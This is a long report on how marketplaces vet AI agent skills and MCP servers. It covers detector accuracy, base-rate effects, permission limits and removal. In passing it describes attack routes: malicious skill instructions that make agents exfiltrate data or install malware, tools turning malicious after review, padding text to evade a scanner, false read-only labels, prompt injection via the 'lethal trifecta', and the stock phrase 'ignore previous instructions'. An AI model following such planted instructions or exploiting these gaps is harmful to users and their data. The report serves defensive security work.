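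OpenAI began accepting apps for ChatGPT in December 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI's basic conditions, which required apps to follow its usage policies, suit all audiences and respect other companies' terms when using their content. Developers now submit plugins, OpenAI's term for packages of MCP connections, skills or both. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to everything in the directory, including plugins that contain only skills.

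Publishers who submit a plugin to OpenAI verify their identity before uploading it. If the plugin includes an MCP server, OpenAI's submission portal scans the server and checks details such as the tools' descriptions, according to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*. The publisher fixes any problems the automated checks find and sends the plugin for review. Once OpenAI approves it, the publisher decides when it goes live.

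Updates get less scrutiny. OpenAI requires a new upload when a publisher changes a skill, but not when it changes an MCP server. Eligible server changes go live after passing automated checks. This saves developers from waiting every time they fix a bug, but the server a user connects to may differ from the one OpenAI reviewed. Postmark-mcp, for instance, became malicious only in an update. If a publisher changes only what runs on its own machines and leaves the tools' descriptions alone, OpenAI may have nothing to detect.

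GitHub's directory builds on the official MCP Registry. A publisher first lists a server in the registry, which requires proving control of the server's name, and then emails GitHub to ask for a place in the directory. GitHub's launch announcement featured servers from established companies such as Dynatrace, which makes monitoring software. Unknown developers can also ask, but GitHub decides which servers to include.

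### Open listing or review first?

One argument for light checks before listing is the number of skills. Vercel was auditing more than 60,000 when it announced its security partnerships. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take one person 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A large company could pay for that, but the MCP Registry depends on community support and has little capacity for moderation. At the same rate, SkillsMP's four million skill files would take more than 300 years. Ten minutes is also a short time to read someone else's code, and each update would need another review.

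A demanding review is hardest on small developers. Li and colleagues point out that people can write a skill without knowing how to program, which is part of the format's appeal. A software company probably already has a privacy policy, a support address and a test account. Someone sharing a skill for formatting recipes probably has none of these and may not bother to create them.

The Model Context Protocol project leaves stricter criteria to marketplaces and companies because users' needs differ. A bank may want a short list of approved servers, while a hobbyist may want to try everything. This arrangement works if users reach the registry through a marketplace or company that applies such criteria.

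OpenAI put every plugin in ChatGPT's first plugin store through automated and human checks before publishing it, and shut the system down in April 2024 after few developers and users had taken it up. Li and colleagues blame the programming knowledge that plugins required and the limited range of things they could do, not the review, so the store's failure is poor evidence that checks drive developers away.

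The main argument for reviewing tools before listing them is that some harm is immediate and permanent. A skill that steals passwords needs to run only once, and removing it the next day does not get the passwords back. When a registry checks little before listing a tool, it also leaves much of the checking to users. If a thousand people install a skill, each is supposed to read it, and many won't know what to look for. The registry could instead have one competent person read it once.

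Speed is a weak argument against requiring automated scans before a tool is listed. ClawHub's standard publishing workflow for plugins waits 30 minutes by default for the checks to finish, and never more than 40. Few developers would mind a half-hour delay much. The more serious problem is that scanners reject some harmless releases, so how well ClawHub's approach would suit other marketplaces depends on how accurate the scanners are. Skills.sh has no upload to hold back, because its skills are already public on GitHub, but Vercel could make its installation program wait for the first audit.

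Human review takes more time and money, so it makes most sense for tools that can do serious damage, such as those that send email or handle confidential files. It protects only people who install from the directory that did the review. If Anthropic rejects a skill, its developer can still publish it on GitHub, and SkillsMP may list it without the developer submitting it.

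## How well does vetting catch harmful tools?

In tests, the best detectors catch more than nine in ten malicious skills, but they also flag some harmless ones. Harmless skills usually outnumber malicious ones in a marketplace by so much that most flagged skills are harmless. Evaluating a detector therefore requires both its recall, which is the share of malicious skills it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless skills it flags.

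### Three designs of detector

The simplest detectors use fixed rules to search a skill's files for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. ClawHub's own scanning engine works this way, and so does skillscan-security, a free detector that no marketplace uses. Rules are fast and produce the same result every time, but they catch only what their authors anticipated. For example, a rule that matches a download command will miss plain-English instructions for the user to copy a script from a web page and paste it into a terminal.

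Rules also can't distinguish a skill that describes an attack from one that carries it out. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) reports that when a small firm ran NVIDIA's detector, SkillSpector, with its rules alone, it recommended against installing 15 of the firm's 53 skills, nearly all of them official plugins. One plugin contained a warning to disregard any folder with a name like "ignore previous instructions", and SkillSpector flagged the warning as an attack.

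Other detectors add a language model, which can read plain English and consider what a skill is for. How much this helps depends on what the model is allowed to do with the rules' findings. In skill-scanner, a Cisco detector that the marketplace SkillMD uses, the model can add findings or make them more serious, but it can't remove any, so false alarms from the rules remain. In SkillSpector, the model reviews all the findings and discards those it can't confirm.

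According to its documentation, NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* scores a skill by adding 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, then multiplying the total by 1.3 if the skill contains scripts. Any total above 50 means "do not install". Two high-severity findings in a skill with only instructions total 50 points, which earns a caution, but in a skill with a script they total 65, which means "do not install". NVIDIA says SkillSpector can't examine some things, including text inside images, encrypted code and what a skill does when it runs.

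The third design uses an agent to investigate the skill. Tencent's A.I.G, which ClawHub uses, first searches and reads the skill's files to learn their purpose. It then compares the skill's described behaviour with its code, and finally reviews its own findings to remove false alarms. Skill-vetter also relies on an agent, but no marketplace runs it on submissions. It is a skill, available on ClawHub, that guides a coding agent through a security check of another skill, which includes inspecting every file and judging whether the access requested fits the skill's purpose.

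### The largest comparison of detectors

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test of six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. Of the malicious skills, 243 came from real marketplaces, and researchers had built the other 643 for testing. They ran each detector that uses a language model with three different models: Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

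The table gives each detector's result with its best model. "Best" here means the highest F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a detector needs both to score well.)

| Detector | Design | Model | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's engine | Rules | None | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | None | 85.1% | 50.4% |
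| skill-scanner | Rules only | None | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and language model | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector | Rules only | None | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Rules and language model | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| A.I.G | Agent | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Skill-vetter did best overall, missing 62 malicious skills and wrongly flagging 37 harmless ones. Among detectors that marketplaces use, skill-scanner did best, missing 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagging 17.8% of harmless ones. It caught slightly more malicious skills than skill-vetter but raised nearly three times as many false alarms.

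Adding a language model made a big difference to recall. The choice of model also mattered, and the commercial one was not always better. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter's recall rose by less than two percentage points, while its false-positive rate rose from 6.3% to 30.8%.

The 7.4% is the recall of ClawHub's engine alone, not of its vetting as a whole. Yang and colleagues did not test the final verdicts of ClawScan, the system that runs the wider review. OpenClaw stated in June 2026 that the engine's signals were background for that review and did not block anything by themselves. Of the engine's 66 catches, 61 came from a single collection of real malicious skills, and only five came from the other six datasets.

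### Why 93% may be too optimistic

A detector's recall in one test may not hold for new attacks, which may look different. Yang and colleagues later ran skill-vetter on SkillSafetyBench, a dataset they had not used before. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had caught 93.0% of malicious skills in the main test, but it missed about 109 of the 154 in SkillSafetyBench, or 71%. With GPT-5.4, it missed about a third. A marketplace that chose its detector by the main test could therefore miss many new attacks.

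Real attacks can also be harder to catch than those researchers invent. Ou and colleagues built SkillLite, a detector that works with small language models. Its F1 was 0.905 and 0.966 on two general benchmarks but only 0.807 on malicious skills from real marketplaces. Wrong labels may explain some of that drop, because the real skills came from the follow-up study whose labels Yang and colleagues partly rejected.

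The detectors that use language models also give different verdicts when they scan the same skill again. Yang and colleagues scanned the same skills three times with Qwen3.6 and the same settings. On the skills from the follow-up study, A.I.G changed its verdict at least once for 64.3%, SkillSpector for 57.4%, skill-vetter for 33.3% and skill-scanner for 16.3%. The overall scores barely moved because the changes roughly cancelled out. But an attacker needs a harmful skill to pass only once, so a marketplace that rescans a skill each time its publisher resubmits it gives the attacker several chances.

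### What detectors get wrong

Most false alarms happen because a detector flags a sensitive operation without checking whether the skill needs it. Of the false alarms that Yang and colleagues examined, 36% concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. One skill, clawcall, makes phone calls on the user's behalf. A detector blocked it for sending its access key to ClawCall, the service that issued the key, although this is how a program logs in.

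In other cases, the detector found a real but non-malicious problem, such as careless code or an incomplete description. Some flags came from words that matched a rule by accident. Others came from files the detector couldn't fully inspect, which leaves their safety uncertain but isn't evidence of an attack.

Misses depend more on the detector's design. Detectors with only rules usually fail to detect the harmful part, while those with a language model often find it but still let the skill through. Findings rated too low or dropped on review account for 64% to 90% of misses in the second group, depending on the detector.

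In more than half of its misses, skill-vetter passed a skill with harmful instructions because the folder held no harmful code. This is a serious gap because the ClawHavoc skills worked this way, directing users to install malware from somewhere else. In 39 cases, skill-scanner's model never received the instructions because they exceeded its input limit. An attacker who knew about the limit could exploit it by padding a skill with text.

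Some of these faults are easy to reduce. Yang and colleagues added two sets of instructions to skill-vetter, telling it not to excuse an attack it had found and not to treat ordinary logins and installations as attacks. On new samples from one of the datasets, skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 then wrongly flagged about 9 of 150 harmless skills, down from about 66, and missed about 6 of 150 malicious ones, down from about 11. On SkillSafetyBench, it missed fewer of the 154 malicious skills with DeepSeek-V4 (about 65, down from about 103) and GPT-5.4 (about 32, down from about 52), but slightly more with Qwen3.6 (about 114, up from about 109).

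### Most flags on a real marketplace are false alarms

In the main test, 95.7% of skill-vetter's flags were correct. But 60% of the skills in that test were malicious, a far higher share than in any marketplace.

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 1% of them are malicious. Skill-vetter, with a recall of 93.0%, would catch 930 of the 1,000 malicious skills. It would also wrongly flag 6.3% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which is 6,237. Only 13% of its 7,167 flags would be correct.

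If *m* is the malicious share of skills, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *mr* / (*mr* + (1 − *m*)*f*). When *m* is small, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong, because harmless skills far outnumber malicious ones. The table repeats the calculation for the highest and lowest published shares of confirmed malicious skills.

| Malicious share | Caught | Missed | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that are correct |
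|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9% (ClawHub at the start of February 2026) | 11,067 | 833 | 5,550 | 67% |
| 1% | 930 | 70 | 6,237 | 13% |
| 0.16% (98,380 skills from public registries) | 149 | 11 | 6,290 | 2% |

When it flags a tool as harmful, the same detector is right two times out of three during an attack like ClawHavoc, but about one time in forty in a quiet period.

A pass is more informative to users than a flag. If 1% of skills were malicious, the 92,833 that skill-vetter let through would include 70 malicious ones. Choosing a random skill from those that passed, instead of from all skills, would reduce a user's risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,300, provided the attacks resembled those in the test.

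These results could be too pessimistic, because some of the harmless skills in the test were unusually hard to classify. Thirty-four of them contain a lot that looks suspicious, and the follow-up study they came from had labelled them malicious. The published scores imply that skill-vetter wrongly flagged about 8 of the 34. Without the harmless skills from the two real-world collections, its false-positive rate would be about 5%, and the 13% would rise only to about 15%.

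The test was also easier than a real marketplace in that Yang and colleagues left out skills whose intent was unclear and skills with a legitimate purpose that could still do harm. A marketplace has to deal with both kinds, and detectors probably flag them most often.

SkillSpector's record on ClawHub suggests that this matters a lot. In the test, it wrongly flagged between 7.0% and 22.2% of harmless skills, depending on the model, but on ClawHub it advised against installing up to 45.8% of all skills. At that rate, if 1% of the skills were malicious and SkillSpector caught all of them, only about 2% of its "do not install" verdicts would be correct. ClawHub may run SkillSpector with a different model or settings, but the gap is large enough that the 13% for skill-vetter could easily be too high for a real marketplace.

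NVIDIA puts SkillSpector's precision at about 87% when it uses a language model. The figure probably refers to vulnerabilities, not malicious skills. It matches the precision Liu and colleagues measured for their vulnerability scanner, and NVIDIA cites their study as the basis for SkillSpector. If the figure referred to malicious skills, about 40% of ClawHub would be malicious, far more than any study has found.

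### Second opinions and source repositories

A marketplace could reduce false alarms by acting only when several detectors agree, but detectors seldom agree. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026) compared five detectors on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one detector flagged 8,402 of the skills, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, found much the same on ClawHub. It compared VirusTotal, ClawHub's rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. Of the skills that any of the three flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one.

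Their explanation is that the detectors look for different things. VirusTotal checks files against known malware, while SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests. If so, a marketplace that blocked skills only when the detectors agreed would let through attacks that only one of them can catch.

However, one of their main pieces of evidence for this is weaker than it looks. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 6.8%. But 192 of the 206 had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector had flagged the other 14.

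Vetters can also look at where a skill comes from. Many skills are part of a larger software project on GitHub, and behaviour that looks strange in the skill alone may make sense in the project. For example, a skill that reads passwords is less worrying if it belongs to a password manager.

Holzbauer and colleagues rechecked a random sample of skills that both Cisco's skill-scanner and their own language-model detector had flagged. They downloaded the repositories, had a language model compare each skill with its project's documentation and code, and scored each project on signs of maturity such as age, activity and popularity. Of 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and a repository, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

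This fits the base-rate calculation, since it suggests that nearly all the flags were false alarms. But it doesn't show that the other 2,872 were harmless. Two researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all benign. Even if 15% of the repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would have a 1 in 20 chance of including none of them.

The method can also miss harmful skills. The 15 cases include only skills whose whole repository looked suspicious, so a harmful skill that someone slipped into a respectable project would probably not count. Attackers can also write a convincing project around a malicious skill, as Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge. The sample left out ClawHub, where the best-documented attacks happened, because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare them with. Repository checks therefore seem better suited to deciding which flagged skills a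 person should examine first than to clearing them automatically.

### What happened when researchers tested Alexa's reviewers

The best evidence on certification by a large company comes from an earlier kind of add-on, voice apps for assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. Outside developers build Alexa's apps, called "skills", and Amazon must certify each one before listing it. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes a 15-month test in which the researchers deliberately submitted apps that broke the rules. Amazon certified all 234 skills that violated its content or privacy policies, and Google certified 148 of 381 similar apps for Google Assistant (39%).

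Amazon rejected 41 of the 234 skills on their first submission, mostly over their privacy policies, according to the team's results page, *Experiment Results*. It told the researchers which rule each skill had broken, and all 41 passed when the researchers resubmitted them.

Neither company disclosed whether people, software or both did the checking, so the experiment doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. The checking was also difficult because an Alexa skill's code runs on the developer's own server, so reviewers could only talk to the skill and see how it replied. Someone reviewing a remote MCP server faces the same problem, but someone reviewing an agent skill can read the whole folder.

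Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added further checks. There is also some sign that certification catches formal faults. *SkillScanner* (2023) examined the code of 93 published Alexa skills and found 14 that lacked a privacy policy or had an invalid name. The versions in Amazon's store had neither fault, so the developers had presumably fixed these faults to get certified.

Problems with content continued, though. *Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?* (McClaran, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used a chatbot to talk to 10,407 of the more popular skills. Problems such as inappropriate material or privacy violations appeared in 7% of the conversations and were linked to content that developers can change without recertification.

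Amazon now has separate certification rules for add-ons to its newer assistant, Alexa+. They cover matters such as the use of other companies' brands, according to Amazon's *Policy Requirements*. The 2020 results don't show how well Amazon applies these rules, let alone how well Anthropic or OpenAI reviews tools for agents. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on those companies' directories to find out.

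### When to block, warn or ask a person to look

Automatic blocking makes most sense when a detector finds something specific with no plausible innocent explanation, such as a file that matches known malware. ClawHub's rules are narrow in this way, and they produced no false alarms on the 591 harmless skills in the test by Yang and colleagues. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or roughly 500 harmless skills in 100,000, so developers would need a way to appeal.

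Blocking on a general risk score is much harder to defend. If ClawHub had applied SkillSpector's recommendations automatically, it would have removed nearly half of its skills. Koc and colleagues argue that no single scanner should decide whether to allow or block a skill. ClawHub's current rules already prevent one scanner, A.I.G, from blocking a skill by itself.

A warning does less damage to an honest developer but leaves the decision to the user. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that software engineers routinely ignore or suppress warnings from security tools. Users without technical training are unlikely to do better if they see warnings on half the skills.

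Warnings are more useful when they describe what a skill can do. A bookkeeper can't judge whether a skill is "high risk", but knows whether a task requires sending files anywhere. OpenClaw now shows a skill's risk level separately from advice on whether to install it. The risk level measures how much power the skill has. A skill that publishes blog posts might get a medium risk level because it can act through the user's account, even though nothing about it seems deceptive.

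For most other flags, the best response is to have a person review the skill. If 1% of skills were malicious, skill-vetter would flag 7,167 of 100,000. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 1,200 hours, or seven months, to review the flagged skills, compared with more than eight years for all 100,000. If a detector flagged 45.8% of skills, reviewing them would take nearly four years, so fewer false alarms would save a marketplace a lot of work. The reviewer could start with skills that can send messages, move money or run commands.

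The reviewer would never see the 70 malicious skills that skill-vetter had passed. The main remaining protection for anyone who installs one is a limit on what the skill can access.

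## How can a gatekeeper limit what an agent may do?

Limits on access work even when nobody has noticed that a skill is malicious. If an agent can read invoices but can't send anything, a malicious skill that no detector caught still can't email those invoices to a stranger. Security engineers call this rule least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

Registries enforce very few of these limits, and some of the limits fail when the publisher's description is false.

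| Limit | Who enforces it | If the publisher's description is false |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens with narrow scopes | The service that holds the data | The limit holds |
| Labels such as "read-only" | The agent application | The application may skip an approval it should have asked for |
| Approval prompts | The agent application and the user | The user may approve something harmful |
| Spending and rate limits | The payment provider, the service or the employer | The limit holds |
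| Isolation from the rest of the machine | The operating system | The limit holds |
| List of approved tools | The employer, through a gateway | An approved tool can still misbehave |
| Ban on a kind of action | The directory that lists the tool | A disguised tool may get listed |

### Skills that can do more than they declare

*Beyond Maliciousness* used a language model to read the full contents of 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub and identify what each could do. Half could run commands on the user's computer, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access passwords or other credentials, but only 5.4% showed signs of malicious intent. When an agent ran the skills in a test environment, only about one in twelve runs involved a command shell, although a single run exercises just part of a skill.

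Users can rarely see these powers in advance. The Agent Skills format has an optional field for listing the tools a skill uses, but only 12.7% of the skills with readable headers listed any. Of those, 59% left out something the skill could do. The field has no way to mention passwords.

The field also works differently from a phone permission. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its approval prompt, but the skill can still call unlisted tools. A dishonest publisher therefore has a good reason to list the email-sending tool.

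Badhe and colleagues propose a stricter rule: a skill may run only if its declared tools are all currently permitted. This rule is weak if the application checks only the declaration, because a skill that declares no tools always passes. The application also has to check each tool call the agent makes while following the skill.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) looks for actions that a user's request doesn't call for. It maps each skill's actions, generates tasks that a user might plausibly set, and reruns the skill with a suspicious action removed. An action counts as excessive if the task still succeeds without it or if the request never authorised it. One skill, "deep-work", is described as tracking work sessions locally and charting them, but its instructions also direct the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, along with details of the computer and its command history.

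They found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or nearly one in ten. The true share could be much lower. Their method scored an F1 of 94.5% on 200 hand-labelled skills, but half of those skills had excessive actions. In the full collection, a false-positive rate of 5% would account for more than 3,000 of the 6,590.

### Access tokens and OAuth scopes

Some of the firmest limits come from the service that holds the data. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that gives a program access to an account without revealing the password to it. When the bookkeeper connects the agent to the firm's email, the email provider shows a page listing the permissions requested, called scopes, such as reading or sending messages. If the bookkeeper agrees, the provider issues an access token that works only for those scopes and checks the token on every request. An agent with a read-only token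 can't send email, even if a skill contains instructions to do so.

Scopes give little protection when they are too broad. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of tools for summarising email that can also send and delete it. Servers also tend to request more scopes as they gain features, and keep them after those features are removed. Anthropic advises users to review the requested scopes carefully, but once a user agrees to a scope, the provider honours it whether or not the tool needs it.

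The tool's publisher may also hold the token. A Notion MCP server obtains its own Notion token to act in a user's account on Notion, a note-taking service. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found this arrangement in 68.1% of the OAuth-enabled servers in a subset it examined. A dishonest operator could use such a token without any call from the agent, so the user would see no approval prompt.

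*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet and found that 380 didn't use OAuth. Some of these may offer only public information, such as weather forecasts, and others use fixed keys instead. But in a wider group of 640 servers, the study found 687 tools whose names and descriptions suggested that a stranger could run commands on the server without logging in.

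A service can also limit an agent to what its user may do. Calls through Salesforce's own MCP server run with the permissions of the person who authorised the connection, according to Salesforce's *General Best Practices*. In *Claude for small business*, Anthropic likewise promises that Claude sees only what the connected account can see. A firm can therefore limit an agent by giving it its own account with few permissions, instead of connecting it through the finance director's.

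### Labels on tools

An MCP tool can carry labels stating, for example, that it only reads data or that it may destroy data. The agent application can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. Under the protocol, if a tool has no labels, applications should assume the riskiest case, such as that it may destroy data.

The protocol does not ensure that a tool's labels are accurate. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Applications are therefore supposed to distrust a server's labels unless they have reason to trust the server. In practice, most trust a server simply because the user installed it.

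Anthropic requires the labels for its directory, and Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing ones. Anthropic also rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing, since one label couldn't describe both. These rules make honest labels more useful, but a false one may still get through. According to its checklist for developers, Anthropic scans each connector (its name for a listed MCP server) automatically and then lists it by default. Reviewers test every tool only if the connector is selected for "Verified" status. In Claude, read-only tools can run without approval for each call, so a tool falsely labelled read-only could change data before the user is asked to approve anything.

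Even accurate labels on individual tools can't show what the tools can do together. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to content from strangers and the ability to send information out. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection in a stranger's content can make it send the private data away. Access to the firm's mailbox gives an agent the first two, because the mail is private and anyone can email the firm. A tool for sending email adds the third. *Beyond Maliciousness* found all three in 628 skills, about 10% of its sample. One remedy is for the application to require approval for any outgoing message once the agent has read something from a stranger.

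### How carefully users read approval prompts

An approval prompt can stop a harmful action only if the user reads and understands it. In a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. Others admitted that they did not, including one who said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

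An experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that even the 47.7% may be too high. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users may do better, because they have more to lose when working on their own projects. Still, the decline suggests that frequent prompts make people less careful.

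Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Because most requests are harmless, this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't accept everything, although they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

Some prompts contain too little information for even a careful reader to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. If a malicious skill supplied the script, the user would have to open the file to find out what it does.

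Approval at installation is even less informative, because the user decides before the skill has done anything. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration from December 2025 in which a skill ran ransomware. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further prompts.

Anthropic has responded by asking users less often. In auto mode, a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, including all but six of those that testers refused, so adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total to just under 90%. Anthropic has an interest in this result, because auto mode makes its product more convenient. After improvements, the system still missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research built to find its weaknesses.

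In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The bookkeeper would then see fewer prompts and depend more on a system whose published tests mostly involve programming.

### Isolation, spending limits and company gateways

The operating system can run an agent or a skill's scripts in isolation, with access to only certain files and network addresses. This works against a dishonest publisher because the operating system blocks any other access, however the publisher describes the skill. Claude Code originally offered no such isolation for skills, but now offers it for both files and the network.

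Isolation doesn't restrict tools that act outside the isolated environment. If the agent has permission to send email through an outside server, a malicious skill running in isolation can still use that tool. Li and colleagues also point out that skills don't have to state what access they need. An employer can therefore confine a skill but can't easily tell whether the limits are too tight or too loose.

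Spending and rate limits restrict how much damage an agent can do. A payment provider could refuse any payment above £500, or an email provider could allow only 20 messages an hour. These limits apply to actual payments and messages, so a false description doesn't help an attacker get around them. But a single email can leak a confidential contract, and a patient attacker can make several payments that are each under the limit.

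Employers can combine these controls in a gateway. *Agent gateway* (Hayes and Downie, 2026), an IBM explainer, describes a control point between a company's agents and the tools they use. The gateway checks which agent is calling and which tools that agent may use, refuses calls to any others, caps spending and keeps a log. It would refuse the invoice agent's call to a payroll tool even if the agent had obtained a payroll password.

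A gateway can inspect an agent's request but not everything the tool does with it. When postmark-mcp began copying emails to its publisher, the agent's request would still have looked like a request to send an ordinary email, so a gateway that had approved the server would have let it through. A script can also bypass the gateway by connecting directly to the internet, unless the company blocks that route. Someone also has to keep the list of approved tools up to date, which is a lot of work for a five-person firm.

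### Anthropic's bar on moving money

The bluntest restriction is to refuse a whole kind of action. Anthropic's directory policy excludes software that transfers money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets, or that carries out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic has given written permission. Developers must acknowledge the rule on financial transactions when they submit a connector, according to Anthropic's *Submitting to the Connectors Directory*. The policy contained the restriction in May and August 2026, and in December the developer checklist still listed money transfers among the uses Anthropic doesn't accept.

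Claude can nevertheless handle money in some cases. In May 2026, Anthropic launched a package for small businesses that connects Claude to PayPal, QuickBooks and other services (Axios, *Anthropic wants small businesses to use Claude*, 2026). The PayPal connection can handle invoices and refunds but requires approval before anything is sent or paid, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Scales Claude AI Across 7 Small Business Apps*. Anthropic may have used its power to make exceptions.

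The rule also doesn't apply to Anthropic's own products. In October, Anthropic introduced an app in which Claude can buy business supplies, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026). Its plans for retailers' shopping agents, released in September, had left checkout to the retailers and to partners such as Visa and Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* (2026).

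Banning payment tools is easier than judging each one, and it makes sense where one mistake could empty an account. But it also keeps out legitimate tools that would require the user's approval before paying. Like the rest of the policy, the ban doesn't cover skills that users install from elsewhere, and developers can change a connector's tools after Anthropic has listed the connector.

### What restrictions cost

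Frequent permission prompts annoy people enough that many turn them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* didn't "want to sit there and click approve all the time", but still reviewed each action when the work affected other teams.

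Interruptions also slow people down. Anthropic reports that users at its business customers who adopted auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes. This figure probably overstates the benefit, since the keenest users may adopt new features first.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolation safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Limits on write access make an agent much less useful, which may be why only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server.

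Some excess access can be removed without stopping a skill from doing its job. When Wu and colleagues changed skills so that excessive actions ran only if a request called for them, excessive actions fell by 88.6%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task in the test. A marketplace could offer developers such changes before publication, so users would see no extra prompts.

### The least access an invoice skill needs

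If the invoice skill from the start of this report requests broad access to everything it uses, the firm could grant it much less.

| The skill asks to | The least it needs | A malicious version could still |
|---|---|---|
| Read, send and delete all the firm's email | Read a mailbox that receives only invoices | Learn suppliers' prices and bank details |
| Read and change the whole shared drive | Read purchase orders and add files to one folder | Save an altered copy of an invoice |
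| Change records and make payments in the accounting software | Read unpaid bills and suggest matches | Present a fake invoice as genuine |
| Run any command, with internet access | Run one script in isolation, with no network | Miscalculate a total on purpose |

The separate mailbox is useful because an email provider may not offer a way to limit an agent's access to a single folder. The firm would also need a separate agent for invoices, because if the bookkeeper's usual agent can send email for other tasks, the invoice skill can send email too.

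With the minimum access, the malicious skill has no obvious way to send data to its author, unless outsiders can open the shared folder. But it could still mislead the bookkeeper by including an instruction to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's in an invoice summary. The bookkeeper would then pay the attacker, even though the agent had only read an invoice and written a summary.

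A carelessly written skill can do damage with the same access, even if its developer meant no harm. *SkillPrivus* (2026) points out that a skill can stay within its permissions and still use personal data for purposes the user wasn't told about. For example, an invoice skill might take home addresses that freelancers gave only to get paid and copy them into a report that the whole office can read.

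Narrower permissions can't prevent either problem, because the skill has to read the invoices and report what they contain. The firm can guard against the fraud by comparing bank details with its existing records and phoning the supplier on a known number before paying a new account.

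## What happens when a listed tool turns out to be harmful?

A marketplace can often remove a harmful tool within hours of a report. But weeks may pass before anyone reports it, and removing the listing doesn't remove copies people have already installed.

### Tools can change after the review

A review covers one version of a tool at one moment. Afterwards the publisher can release a new version or, if the tool runs on the publisher's own machines, change it without releasing anything. A skill can also rely on an outside web page whose owner can rewrite it at any time. Users may not notice such changes. Of the marketplaces in *Inside the Skill Market*, only ClawHub gives version information. Most studies of how skills affect agents also evaluate each skill at only one version, according to *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), which traced the revisions of 3,159 skills.

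In June 2026, the security company AIR revealed that it had published a harmless test skill that only collected the user's email address. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and that by AIR's account the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR had a reason to make the problem look large because it was about to launch a skill marketplace. The scanners' failure is easier to believe, because another security company, Trail of Bits, had bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

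In a real attack, cloned skills on skills.sh reached 1.7 million installs. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the clones were harmless when they appeared on 5 July, turned malicious on 11 July and stayed on the site until 2 August.

### From report to removal

Suppose the finance team learns from its supplier that the invoice skill has been forwarding attachments. The team has to work out whom to tell. For a server in the official MCP Registry, Model Context Protocol's guidance is to report it to the package registry that hosts the code, such as npm, and then open an issue on the MCP Registry's GitHub page. A bookkeeper who has never used GitHub may be unable to complete the second step.

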